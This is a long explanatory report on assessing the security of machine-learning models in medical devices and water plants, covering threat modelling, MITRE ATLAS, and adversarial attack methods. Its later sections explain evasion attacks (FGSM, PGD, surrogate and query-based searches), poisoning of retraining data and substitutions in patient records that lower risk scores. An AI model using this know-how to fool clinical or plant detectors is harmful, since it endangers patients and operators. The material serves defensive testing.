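The table of links gives a wrong reading and a fatal overdose the same weight, which is a weakness in a working tool. System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) starts from the harm instead. It grew out of a safety-engineering method that treats an accident as a failure of control. On this view, a system can injure someone even if every part works as designed, for example when the insulin model receives a false reading.

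Hallajiyan and colleagues set out the method in five steps, which apply to the glucose system as follows:

1. **Losses.** The analyst names the outcomes that nobody can accept. Here they are the patient's death or serious injury.
2. **Hazards.** These are states of the system that could lead to a loss, such as blood glucose that is too low or stays too high.
3. **Control actions.** These are the commands that change the patient's state. The model recommends a dose, the phone sends it and the pump injects it.
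4. **Unsafe conditions.** The analyst works out when each command becomes dangerous. An injection is unsafe if glucose is already low, or if the pump repeats a dose because the confirmation of the first one got lost. Giving no insulin is unsafe if glucose is high.
5. **Constraints.** These are rules that keep the unsafe conditions from arising. The pump might refuse to exceed a set amount in any four hours, whatever the phone commands, and the app might refuse to calculate a dose from an old reading.

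Mitra and colleagues work through one case in which the hazard is low blood glucose and the control action that causes it is an injection of excess insulin. The attacker gets onto the network through a home router with a known, unpatched flaw, then alters glucose readings on their way to the cloud so that the model recommends too much insulin.

Patching the router closes that path, but the attacker could still reach the readings through the phone or the Bluetooth link. A dose limit in the pump reduces the harm from all of these routes, including any the analyst missed. Because a patient may occasionally need an unusually large dose, a clinician has to help set the limit.

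Hallajiyan and colleagues think manufacturers can usually complete the first three steps with what they know about their device and its clinical use. The last two require security expertise that many medical ML developers lack.

### SAMD and its accuracy figures

Hallajiyan and colleagues built SAMD to automate much of that security work. An analyst gives the tool a description of the system, a map of its connections, the ML technique and the known attacks on that technique. SAMD then works in three stages:

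1. It extracts the names of technologies, such as operating systems and communication protocols, from the device's documents. Two language-processing models do the extraction, and the tool discards any name that does not appear word for word in the text.
2. It searches the CVE catalogue for each technology and fetches up to ten of the most recent entries. A language model, GPT-4o, then decides whether each flaw could plausibly let someone feed false data to the device.
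3. It has a language model write an attack scenario in five stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

The researchers tested SAMD on five FDA-cleared products. One recommends insulin doses, another measures bone density from CT scans, and a third looks for diabetic eye disease. The fourth grades embryos, and the fifth measures pulse and breathing from video. SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the documents and added no false ones, for a reported precision of 100%.

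That figure does not account for technologies missing from the documents. Manufacturers keep many details confidential, and the documents named no firmware for any of the five products. An assessor who relied on the documents would leave firmware off the map, although it runs in the sensors and pumps where false data can enter.

The second stage fetched 165 CVE entries and kept 57 as relevant. Human reviewers agreed with 36 of the 57, or 63.2%. For the insulin product, they agreed with only four of nine. To check for misses, the reviewers examined 22 of the 108 entries the tool had rejected and found none relevant. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if 12 of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of 22 would still have had about a 5% chance of containing none.

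Fetching only the ten most recent entries per search leaves a larger gap. Of the 36 confirmed flaws, 35 dated from 2025. Hospitals keep equipment for many years, and an old flaw in an old device may be the easiest to exploit. Mitra and colleagues mention a retinal camera that came with a computer running Windows 7, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2020. Such a limited search could miss the flaws that matter most on that machine.

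The 95.3% accuracy of the attack scenarios needs the most care. It is the mean of five product scores, four of them 100% and one 76.5%. The lowest-scoring product had 17 of the 36 scenarios, so 32 of 36, or about 89%, passed overall. The researchers also generated scenarios only for the 36 flaws that people had already confirmed. Without that human check, SAMD would have written scenarios for all 57, and the 32 that passed would have made up about 56%.

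Two other language models judged whether the scenarios were correct, and a scenario passed only if both accepted every step. This is stricter than using one judge, but the judges assessed whether the steps fitted the system description and the CVE entry, and nobody carried out the attacks. People also checked five sample scenarios by hand, one for each product, and found 96.2% of GPT-4o's steps correct.

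SAMD's clearest advantage is speed. The researchers estimate that a person needs about two minutes to judge each CVE entry and ten more to write out the attack steps for a relevant one. For the eye disease product, this would take about five and a half hours, compared with roughly three minutes for SAMD. They still recommend a final human review. At two minutes each, checking the 57 selected entries would take about two hours, which is worthwhile because it would remove 21 irrelevant ones. Newer models than GPT-4o might make fewer mistakes, but they could not supply details that the manufacturer left out of the documents.

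### The plant, level by level

Plant engineers often describe their networks with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from the physical process up to the business offices. CISA and its partners use it to show where AI appears.

| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | Supplying data to train models and spot deviations |
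| 1: Local controllers | Programmable controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: Local supervision | Control systems and operator displays | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Historian (a database of past measurements), production management | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office and company-wide systems | Language models and agents for workflow, combined analysis of plant and office data |

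According to the guidance, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, while language models mostly work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

Suppose an anomaly detector monitors a tank at a water plant. A level sensor sends its reading to a controller, which opens or closes the inlet valve. The supervisory system collects the reading from the controller, and the historian stores it. The detector, at level 3, reads its data from the historian and sends alarms to the operator's display at level 2. Every few months, engineers retrain the detector on data stored in the historian.

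The point where a false reading enters this path determines which components it can affect. If someone tampers with the sensor, both the controller and the detector receive the false value. The controller may overfill the tank while the detector receives a normal reading, although the detector might detect a mismatch between the reported level and the flow of water.

If someone changes the reading only in the historian, the controller still has the true value and keeps the tank at the right level. Only the detector receives the false reading, which can help an attacker hide harm they are causing elsewhere in the process. The false reading may also end up in the next training set. The map should therefore show two routes from the historian to the model, one for live data and one for retraining.

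CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the plant network to the AI system, so that the system needs no persistent connection back in. This makes it harder for someone who takes over the AI system to reach the controllers. It offers little protection against falsified sensor readings, because the design does not include a check on whether the outgoing data are true.

Real plants also depart from these levels. A sensor with its own cloud service may send data from level 0 straight to a vendor, and a maintenance contractor may have remote access to level 2. According to the guidance, a vendor's lack of transparency can hide functions that make outside connections. A diagram of the intended network will not show these connections, but traffic logs or a trial on separate equipment during staged testing might.

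### How maps go wrong

Manufacturers and regulators examine a medical device before anyone knows exactly what it will connect to. Hallajiyan and colleagues point out that patients and healthcare providers often connect the ML software to its sensors and pumps themselves, without security expertise. An app that accepts five glucose meters, two phone operating systems and four pumps allows 40 combinations. A manufacturer can examine the 11 parts separately, but it is unlikely to test every combination, and the 40 do not include meters released later.

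A hospital can narrow this down by recording which combinations it issues. For equipment that patients buy themselves, the manufacturer may have to publish a list of what to avoid.

Retraining the model can also make a map wrong, even if every connection stays the same. In the US, a manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change that follows the plan needs no supplementary application if the approved device remains safe and effective. A hospital's model may therefore change legally after purchase, so the map should record both the plan and the model's current version.

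Undocumented retraining is harder to spot. If the model file is on site, the assessor can compare its hash with the one in the AI SBOM. A mismatch shows that the file has changed but not why. If the vendor hosts the model, the customer has no file to check, but it can send the same test inputs every week and compare the outputs. Identical outputs do not prove that the model is the same, though. A new SBOM for every release would help, but CISA and its co-authors acknowledge that hosted software changes so often that the documents could overwhelm both vendors and customers.

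Staff may also bring in AI tools on their own. A night-shift engineer, for instance, might paste an alarm history into a public chatbot and ask which valve to check first. Plant data then leave the site and the chatbot's answer influences the process, yet the chatbot appears in neither the purchase records nor any SBOM. According to the American Hospital Association (2026), the coordinating council's guide is meant to help hospitals identify existing and evolving uses of AI in their technology.

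CISA and its partners recommend logging connections to AI services and tracking which machines and accounts send data out. These logs can reveal the engineer's use of the chatbot on a company computer, but not on a personal phone connected to a mobile network, so the assessor also has to ask people. An engineer who expects a reprimand has reason not to mention the chatbot, so asking which tools make the night shift easier will probably reveal more than asking about policy breaches.

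## Choosing which attackers to test for

A hospital or plant usually has more attack routes than anyone has time to test. The assessor has to choose which attackers to imitate, then describe each one precisely enough that a tester knows what to try and when to stop.

### Writing a threat model that a tester can use

A usable threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, the number of queries allowed, the permitted change to the input, and what counts as success. "An attacker could manipulate the images" is too vague to test, because two testers could work from it and still disagree about whether the model had passed.

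Two hypothetical examples show the level of detail needed. In the first, an insurer pays for eye injections when a model finds advanced disease in a photograph of the patient's retina, and a dishonest clinic wants payment for healthy patients. In the second, a supervisor at a water plant is stealing a treatment chemical. The plant's anomaly detector reads its data from the historian, and the supervisor has permission to correct records there.

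| | Billing fraudster | Plant insider |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Payment for injections that patients do not need | No alarm while the plant underdoses the chemical |
| Knowledge | The payment rules and many retinal photographs, but not the model's parameters | The process, the sensors and the alarm threshold, but not the model's parameters |
| Access | Can change a photograph before sending it | Can change live and stored readings in the historian, but not the controllers |
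| Queries | 40 practice claims, each paid or refused | None directly, but can watch the alarm screen for two weeks |
| Permitted change | Test A: at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 in any pixel. Test B: any photograph, including another patient's | Three sensors, within their normal range, and 1% of the records for the next retraining |
| Success | The insurer pays at least one of 60 new claims that it would refuse with the original photograph | No alarm during six hours of underdosing that the detector flags from the true readings |

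Test A limits the attacker to a perturbation budget of ε = 4. This limit makes sense if someone at the insurer looks at the photographs and would notice a larger change. If nobody looks at them, the test overstates the model's robustness, because the clinic could send a photograph of a patient who really is ill, an attack that test B covers. The permitted change should therefore depend on how inputs are checked in practice, and a process engineer is the right person to set it for the plant.

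The test uses 60 independent attempts because a method that worked on 5% of photographs would fail all 60 only about 5% of the time (0.95^60 = 0.046). If all 60 fail, that is fair evidence that the success rate is below 5%, but a clinic that files thousands of claims could still profit from a method that works 2% of the time.

An attack in the table succeeds only if it results in a payment, not just a changed score. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls for more precise threat models, and in their 2023 conference slides they argue that these should describe the whole system, not only the model. They give the example of Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix ML with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that rely on many queries, and the result does not come back instantly. A spammer has to get past every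 layer, just as the clinic has to get past the insurer's billing rules and audits.

### Using ATLAS beside ATT&CK

Assessors who start without a list tend to think of the attacks in recent headlines. Two public catalogues from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, help them consider others. ATT&CK covers conventional intrusions, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. In both, a tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS case studies list the techniques in the order someone used them.

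The May 2026 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques (about 170 with sub-techniques) and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. EC-Council, a security training body, gives matching figures and also counts 35 mitigations. In September 2025 the catalogue had 112 techniques and sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). This growth is a poor measure of rising crime, because much of it came from a project in which MITRE and companies such as Microsoft, Siemens and HCA Healthcare set out to expand the catalogue (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). ATLAS now has monthly releases, so an assessment should state which one it used.

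Some of the case studies in ATLAS are not crimes. In one, from 2020, Microsoft's own red team queried an internal model until it could build a copy, used the copy to find inputs that the model mishandled, and got the real model to approve cloud resources it should have refused. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases drawn mainly from ATLAS and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, and that a real attacker would have gained nothing worthwhile from others. ATLAS has since added a maturity grade for each technique, which an assessor can use to filter the list before choosing tests. The grade "feasible" means only that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

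ATT&CK is larger. Version 20, released in October 2026, has 227 techniques for business networks and 78 for industrial control systems, not counting sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). One of its new entries describes a campaign against US water utilities.

Suppose an outsider wants to do what the plant supervisor can do. ATT&CK covers the first half of the attack, in which the intruder phishes an employee's password and moves from the office network to the historian. ATLAS covers the rest. Its AI Model Access tactic covers how much access the intruder has to the detector, for example whether they can copy the model file or only watch for alarms. AI Attack Staging covers preparing the false records, perhaps by practising on a copy of the detector. For each step the assessor notes whether the plant would detect it and whether a tester should attempt it.

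The supervisor and the eye clinic both skip the first half, since the clinic has a legitimate account with the insurer. The clinic would also do its staging on its own computers, where the insurer has no logs. Monitoring is therefore a weak defence until the first claim arrives.

*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) examines 333 MITRE ATT&CK techniques relevant to healthcare, but MITRE ATLAS publishes explicit cross-references for only 33 of them. The researchers matched the rest at the level of tactics and labelled those matches as their own inferences, which is a good practice for assessors to follow. NIST (2026) released a draft of its next taxonomy on 9 November, with a separate index for attacks on AI agents. Comments are open until 18 December, so identifiers from the draft may still change.

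### What real attackers have done

Many published evasion attacks use gradients. A gradient shows how strongly, and in which direction, changing each pixel affects the model's score, so the attacker can change all the pixels at once in the most damaging way. The attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate the gradient exactly. Without them, an attacker can calculate gradients on a similar model and hope that the altered input also fools the target.

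Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms, for cases of this kind and found none. A security company then gave them data from a working detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector had been unable to classify some 9,000 phishing pages with confidence and had passed them to human experts. The vast majority of those pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

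This is good evidence that simple methods work against a modern detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses complex ones, because the sample contains only pages near the decision boundary. If an attacker had used gradients well enough for the detector to confidently pass a page as harmless, that page would not have been among the 9,000. The researchers say of their title claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

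Their explanation for it is economic. An attack makes sense when

p × G > C

where p is the chance of success, G the gain and C the cost, and an attacker with several workable options will tend to pick the cheapest. Researchers usually measure cost in queries, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, and the slower team may well have spent more on salaries than it could have saved on queries. Applied to the eye clinic, this reasoning favours test B. Borrowing another patient's photograph takes minutes, while adjusting pixels takes expertise and probably a substitute model.

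*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still takes this position. It calls gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders cannot see or query the model and because the features of network traffic constrain one another. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues on whether any real intruder has used gradients, so it should not count as independent evidence on that question.

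*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. The search would probably take longer, because gradients show which changes matter most, but the weakness exists either way. Gradients can therefore give a tester an efficient way to find a weakness that a real attacker would find by guessing.

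#### What practitioners report

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports an April to July 2023 survey that asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could access. About 15% of them worked at healthcare companies.

| Attack assumption | Share of respondents whose system met it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can reach both the model itself and its inputs (white-box evasion) | 4.1% |
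| Outsiders can submit inputs but not reach the model (black-box evasion) | 34.6% |
| Outsiders can reach the training data | 6.6% |
| The team fine-tunes models from third parties | 48.1% |

Query limits tended towards the extremes. About 36% of respondents allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100 and another 16% set no limit. Only 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the 11 black-box evasion attacks in an earlier review needed. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works where there is no limit, so the 5% figure understates how many systems these attacks could reach. About 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries.

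Research on poisoning looks less realistic. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but most respondents gave outsiders no access to their training data. Some, however, took a large part of their data from public sources, where an outsider could tamper with it before collection. The more common exposure is probably the one in the last row of the table, since a third-party model can already contain a backdoor.

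These figures all concern outsiders, so they are of some use for the eye clinic but very little for the supervisor, who already has the access that most respondents deny to outsiders.

#### Clinical and industrial models

This evidence includes no documented attack on a deployed clinical or industrial model. The check of the incident database dates from 2022 and covered one family of attacks. CyberDefenders' examples from ATLAS involve malware classifiers, a cloud service, a chatbot and language models. However, Grosse and colleagues mention that practitioners in an earlier study had reported real cases of both poisoning and evasion, so attacks on models in general also happen outside the laboratory.

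An assessor can write that the public record of adversarial attacks on these systems is thin, but not that no attack has happened, because hospitals and plants rarely keep the inputs that would reveal one. The record may improve sooner for language models. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI agents that Zenity Labs deployed to observe how real attackers treat them.

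### The intrusions of autumn 2026

AI has become a common tool for attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs designed for red teams that let AI agents run hacking tools with little supervision.

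According to the NCSC, the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But the weaknesses they exploit are not new, and a typical attacker already had access to the same tools. The attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, reports that CISA and other agencies similarly say these attackers give up stealth for speed.

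The attacks have reached the kinds of organisation that run plants. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 177 reported attacks involving AI in 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. It counts published reports, so growing press interest may explain part of the increase.

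These reports describe attackers using AI as a tool. They contain little about attacks on hospital or plant models, so it would be a mistake to cite them as evidence of such attacks. They still matter to the choice of threat model because some of the attacks compromised systems and gave the intruders a foothold for further activity, according to the NCSC post quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026). An intruder who gets from such a foothold to the historian has much the same access as the dishonest supervisor, so the insider threat model deserves more weight than the number of dishonest supervisors would suggest.

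Cheaper attacks could also weaken the economic argument of Apruzzese and colleagues. If an AI agent can supply the expertise that gradient attacks require, C falls. But C also falls for simple attacks, so attackers may have no reason to switch, and no agent can calculate a model's exact gradients without its parameters. The NCSC expects AI to change attackers' speed and scale more than their goals, but its tone has sharpened since November. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, warns that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations." The finding that nothing was novel covers only one autumn's attacks, so an assessor should check it again before relying on it next year.

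### Likely attackers or the worst case

Some argue that assessors should first test for the attacks that attackers already use. These attacks are the most likely to happen, and their fixes are usually well understood. A defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still useful, because most attackers have limited knowledge. On this view, a hospital should close a forgotten account that gives strangers write access to its image archive before it spends its budget on gradient attacks.

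One argument for testing the worst case is that a wrong insulin dose can kill, so even a small chance of an attack may deserve attention. Another is that attacks on models are hard to see, so many could happen without any being reported. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of being noticed and published by its victim, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no reports after 300 attacks (0.99^300 = 0.049). The 1% figure is invented, but nobody has a good estimate.

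On its own, that argument would justify testing for any attack that leaves no trace, however far-fetched. It is convincing only when someone can also name an attacker with a motive and show that the harm would be severe. Repeated fraud is easier to discover than a single altered scan, because the payments leave a record even if the images look normal.

*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* offers a partial compromise. It puts a technique in its top tier if at least ten recorded entities have used it, or at least six if ATT&CK lists no more than two data sources for detecting it. This moves techniques that are hard to detect up the list. A technique that nobody has ever observed still cannot reach the top tier, so the method does not settle the dispute over attacks on models.

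Suppose the water plant can pay for 20 test days. The two positions might divide them like this:

| Work | Likely attackers first | Worst case first |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to reach the historian from the internet or an office account | 8 | 3 |
| Simple changes to records or to the alarm threshold | 6 | 3 |
| An insider who gradually alters the retraining data | 3 | 5 |
| A white-box search for sensor changes that the detector misses | 1 | 7 |
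| Repeating failed tests after the fixes | 2 | 2 |

The first plan is more likely to find the forgotten account. But if the detector catches every clumsy change, the plant's staff may believe, without having tested it, that it would also catch a careful one. The second plan would give a much better idea of what a skilled insider could hide, but three days may not be enough to find out how easily an outsider could get the same access.

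The first plan is the better starting point for most sites, but the white-box search should move to the beginning and last two or three days. The search is easier for an assessor than for an attacker because the plant can provide the model file. If small changes to three sensors defeat the detector, the plant should assume that anyone who can write to the historian can evade it, and most of the remaining days should go to protecting that access. If the detector withstands the search, the result is less conclusive because a better search might have succeeded, but the assessor has some reason to spend less time on weaker versions of the same attack.

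The second plan suits an insulin pump with no dose limit, because nothing else would catch the model's error. It is hard to justify for the eye clinic's insurer, because an audit can detect the insurer's financial losses and sometimes recover the money.

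## Testing clinical models with altered inputs

An evasion test searches for a small change to an input that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. It relies on the fact that many tiny changes can add up to a large shift in the model's score if they all push the score in the same direction.

### A risk model worked by hand

A linear model multiplies each feature of a patient's record by a weight and adds up the results:

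s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose a tester may change each feature by at most ε. Moving xᵢ by ε moves the score by ε|wᵢ|, up or down depending on the direction. If the tester picks the harmful direction for every feature, the score shifts by the largest possible amount:

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The decision flips when this shift exceeds the distance from the score to the threshold.

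A hypothetical model flags a ward patient as likely to deteriorate when its score is above zero. It uses three features, each measured in standard deviations from the average patient so that the same ε can apply to all of them.

| | Weight | Patient's value | Value after a change of 0.4 | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 0.9 | 1.0 (23 a minute) | 0.6 (21 a minute) | 0.90 | 0.54 |
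| Systolic blood pressure | −0.6 | −0.5 (115 mmHg) | −0.1 (123 mmHg) | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Age | 0.5 | 0.4 (71 years) | 0.0 (65 years) | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Constant b | | | | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Score | | | | **0.70** | **−0.10** |

The absolute weights add up to 2.0, so the score reaches the threshold at ε = 0.70/2.0 = 0.35, and any larger ε can flip the decision. With ε = 0.4, the score falls by 0.8 and the patient is no longer flagged. None of the three changes would have removed the flag alone, since the largest lowers the score by only 0.36.

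Images are easier to attack because they have so many features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If a model gave every value a weight of the same size, a change aligned with the weights would shift the score about 388 times (the square root of the number of values) as far as a typical random change of the same size, because random changes mostly cancel out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*. Random noise of up to 20 brightness levels out of 255 had almost no effect on seven models that read tissue images, while a calculated pattern within the same limit cut one model's accuracy to 12%.

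### One step or many

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. Close to any particular image, however, it behaves roughly like a linear model, and the gradient takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this to alter every value in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x), y))

The parameters θ stay fixed, and only the input x changes. On the three-feature model, FGSM produces exactly the changes in the table.

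On a deep network, the gradient itself changes as the image changes, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(xₜ), y)))

Here α is the step size. The projection Π pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range. If a pixel starts at 100 with ε = 4 and α = 1, it can reach 104 in four steps, and Π cancels a fifth step upward. Testers often repeat the search from several random starting points within the limit, because a single run can get stuck.

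PGD measures how much damage a change of limited size can do. The Carlini-Wagner attack, another common white-box test, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Both require the model's parameters and the code that prepares its inputs. If that code shrinks or sharpens a scan before the model receives it, a test that skips the code may find changes that would not cause errors in actual use.

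### Testing without the parameters

If a supplier refuses to hand over the model file, the tester can train a substitute model, called a surrogate, on similar data or on the target model's outputs, and use the surrogate's gradients in place of the target's. This takes few queries, but it misses any weakness that the two models do not share.

If the product returns a numerical score, the tester can estimate the gradient directly. In the three-feature example, raising the breathing rate by 0.1 raises the score from 0.70 to 0.79, so its weight is 0.9. Four queries recover all three weights. The same method would take over 150,000 queries for the colour image, so practical attacks change many pixels at once, which gives a rougher estimate. Score queries work poorly when the product rounds its scores, because rounding can hide small but useful changes.

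When a product returns only a decision, the tester can start from an input that already gets the wanted answer, such as an unflagged patient's record, and move it towards the flagged patient's record as long as the answer stays the same. A binary search finds the boundary where the answer changes to within a thousandth of the original distance in ten queries. The tester then moves along the boundary to look for a point closer to the flagged record. On images this can take thousands of queries, and a tester who stops early will overstate how large a change the model can withstand.

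An assessor working for the hospital should push for the model file, or at least a test copy with no query limit, because attackers may have more time than the assessor. The assessor can label the finding in the report with Vassilev and colleagues' identifiers, NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.025 for black-box evasion.

### Choosing ε for scans

Readers need to know the scale to interpret a value of ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.02 is about five brightness levels out of 255. Wang and colleagues used a limit of 20 levels, which is about 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about four times as large.

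For many undefended models, even the smallest perturbation budget is enough to reduce accuracy sharply. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites experiments in which ε = 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this ε lets each pixel change by about one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The choice of ε matters more for a model with some resistance, which might pass when pixels can change by one level but fail when they can change by four.

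At the other extreme, a large perturbation budget tests very little. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* describes an FGSM attack on mammograms that lowered accuracy by up to 30%, but the altered images' similarity to the originals fell below 0.2 on the SSIM index, where 1 means identical. A radiographer would probably reject such an image before a model scored it.

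CT needs extra care because its raw values cover thousands of levels and radiologists view only part of that range at a time. A change of 16 units is about 1% of a lung view 1,500 units wide, but 20% of a brain view 80 units wide. The tester should therefore state ε in the scanner's own units and inspect the altered scan in the views that clinicians use.

It's better to report accuracy at several values of ε than at one. The main result can then use the largest change that readers don't notice, as long as someone looks at the images.

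### Heart traces and patient records

*Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* calls projected gradient descent (PGD) the most common way to find harmful changes when there is a limit on how much each value can change. But on an electrocardiogram (ECG), PGD can add a jagged ripple to a line that should be smooth. A ripple of 0.05 millivolts is half a millimetre high on standard ECG paper, so a cardiologist might well see it. Limiting how quickly the added change can vary over time gives a more believable trace.

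The channels of an ECG also depend on one another. In a standard recording, lead II equals lead I plus lead III at every moment. If a tester alters each lead independently by up to ε, the two sides of this equation can differ by as much as 3ε, and a simple check would detect the difference. The tester should alter only the channels that the machine measures and recalculate the rest from them.

Patient records have more rules of this sort. The hospital knows the patient's date of birth, so the six-year change of age in the worked example is unrealistic. With age fixed, the remaining weights add up to 1.5, and a budget of 0.4 lowers the score only from 0.70 to 0.10. The patient stays flagged, and the attacker would need an ε above 0.47 to remove the flag. The first calculation therefore made the model look weaker than it is. Other values have to agree with each other, such as body mass index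 with height and weight, or systolic with diastolic pressure. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) checks its attacks against medical constraints for this reason.

A sensible limit ε on changes to a measured value is the difference between two honest measurements of the same patient, which a nurse can estimate better than a security tester. Diagnoses, billing codes and free text have no such scale. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) gives hypothetical examples of how an attacker could manipulate them using entries that can each be true by themselves. Replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" lowers a patient's opioid risk score, and choosing different billing codes turns a refused claim into a paid one. For these inputs, the tester has to replace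 ε with a list of permitted substitutions, which a clinician should approve.

The same article mentions rotating a photograph of a mole to a particular angle. This changes almost every pixel value but doesn't look suspicious, because a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. A test that only allows perturbations within a small ε would exclude this rotation.

### Early results on medical images

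The 2019 article drew on experiments with three image classifiers that Finlayson, Chung and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). They used PGD with 20 steps and ε = 0.02. For the black-box tests, they trained a second model with the same architecture, altered images to attack it, and then tested those images on the first model. They also tried a visible patch optimised to work on any image.

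| Accuracy | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD with full access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD through a surrogate | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Optimised patch, full access | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised patch through a surrogate | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control. It suggests that covering part of the image was not what made the optimised patches so damaging.

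Finlayson and colleagues also point out that an insurer could detect the simplest fraud, sending another patient's picture. A retina is about as distinctive as a fingerprint, so the insurer could compare each photograph with the patient's earlier ones. If the insurer in the earlier example added this check, the dishonest eye clinic would have more reason to alter pixels, and the assessor more reason to test for such changes. In 2019 the researchers knew of no such attack in health care.

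### Current imaging and foundation models

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to particular tasks. Wang and colleagues tested seven that turn tissue images into numerical features, which a small classifier then uses to identify the tissue. The researchers optimised one fixed noise pattern against a model called UNI2-h, using 900 images and about 13 minutes on a single graphics card. They then added the pattern to images they had not used for the attack or the classifiers.

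The adversarial pattern reduced UNI2-h's accuracy to 12.3%, close to random guessing among nine tissue types. It also worked on models whose parameters the attack never used, reducing Virchow2's accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-Gigapath's from 96.4% to 48.7%. On a separate collection of tumour images, accuracy dropped by about 20%.

An attacker who knows which image to alter can do more damage to it with a pattern tailored to that image than with a fixed pattern used on every image. Tailored patterns cut accuracy on their target images from 97.4% to zero but left accuracy on other images at 95%. A test report that covers only one of these attacks is incomplete, because an attacker could use the fixed pattern to tamper with a scanner's output in bulk and the tailored one to target a particular patient.

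Wang and colleagues tested seven public models that share one basic architecture, using small tiles of tissue rather than whole-slide diagnoses. These experiments do not show, as the paper concludes, that even proprietary, regulated products can be compromised without access to the model. A hospital should still ask its supplier which foundation model a product uses, because an attacker can practise privately on a public one.

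Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, set no limit on pixel changes. They used an image generator to rebuild each X-ray and adjusted the generator's text input until the classifier failed. On a task with 15 disease labels, this lowered the AUROC of three classifiers from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. The rebuilt images were closer to the originals (SSIM 0.91) than those from PGD (0.81) or FGSM (0.52). Smoothing the images raised one classifier's AUROC only from 0.444 to 0.458.

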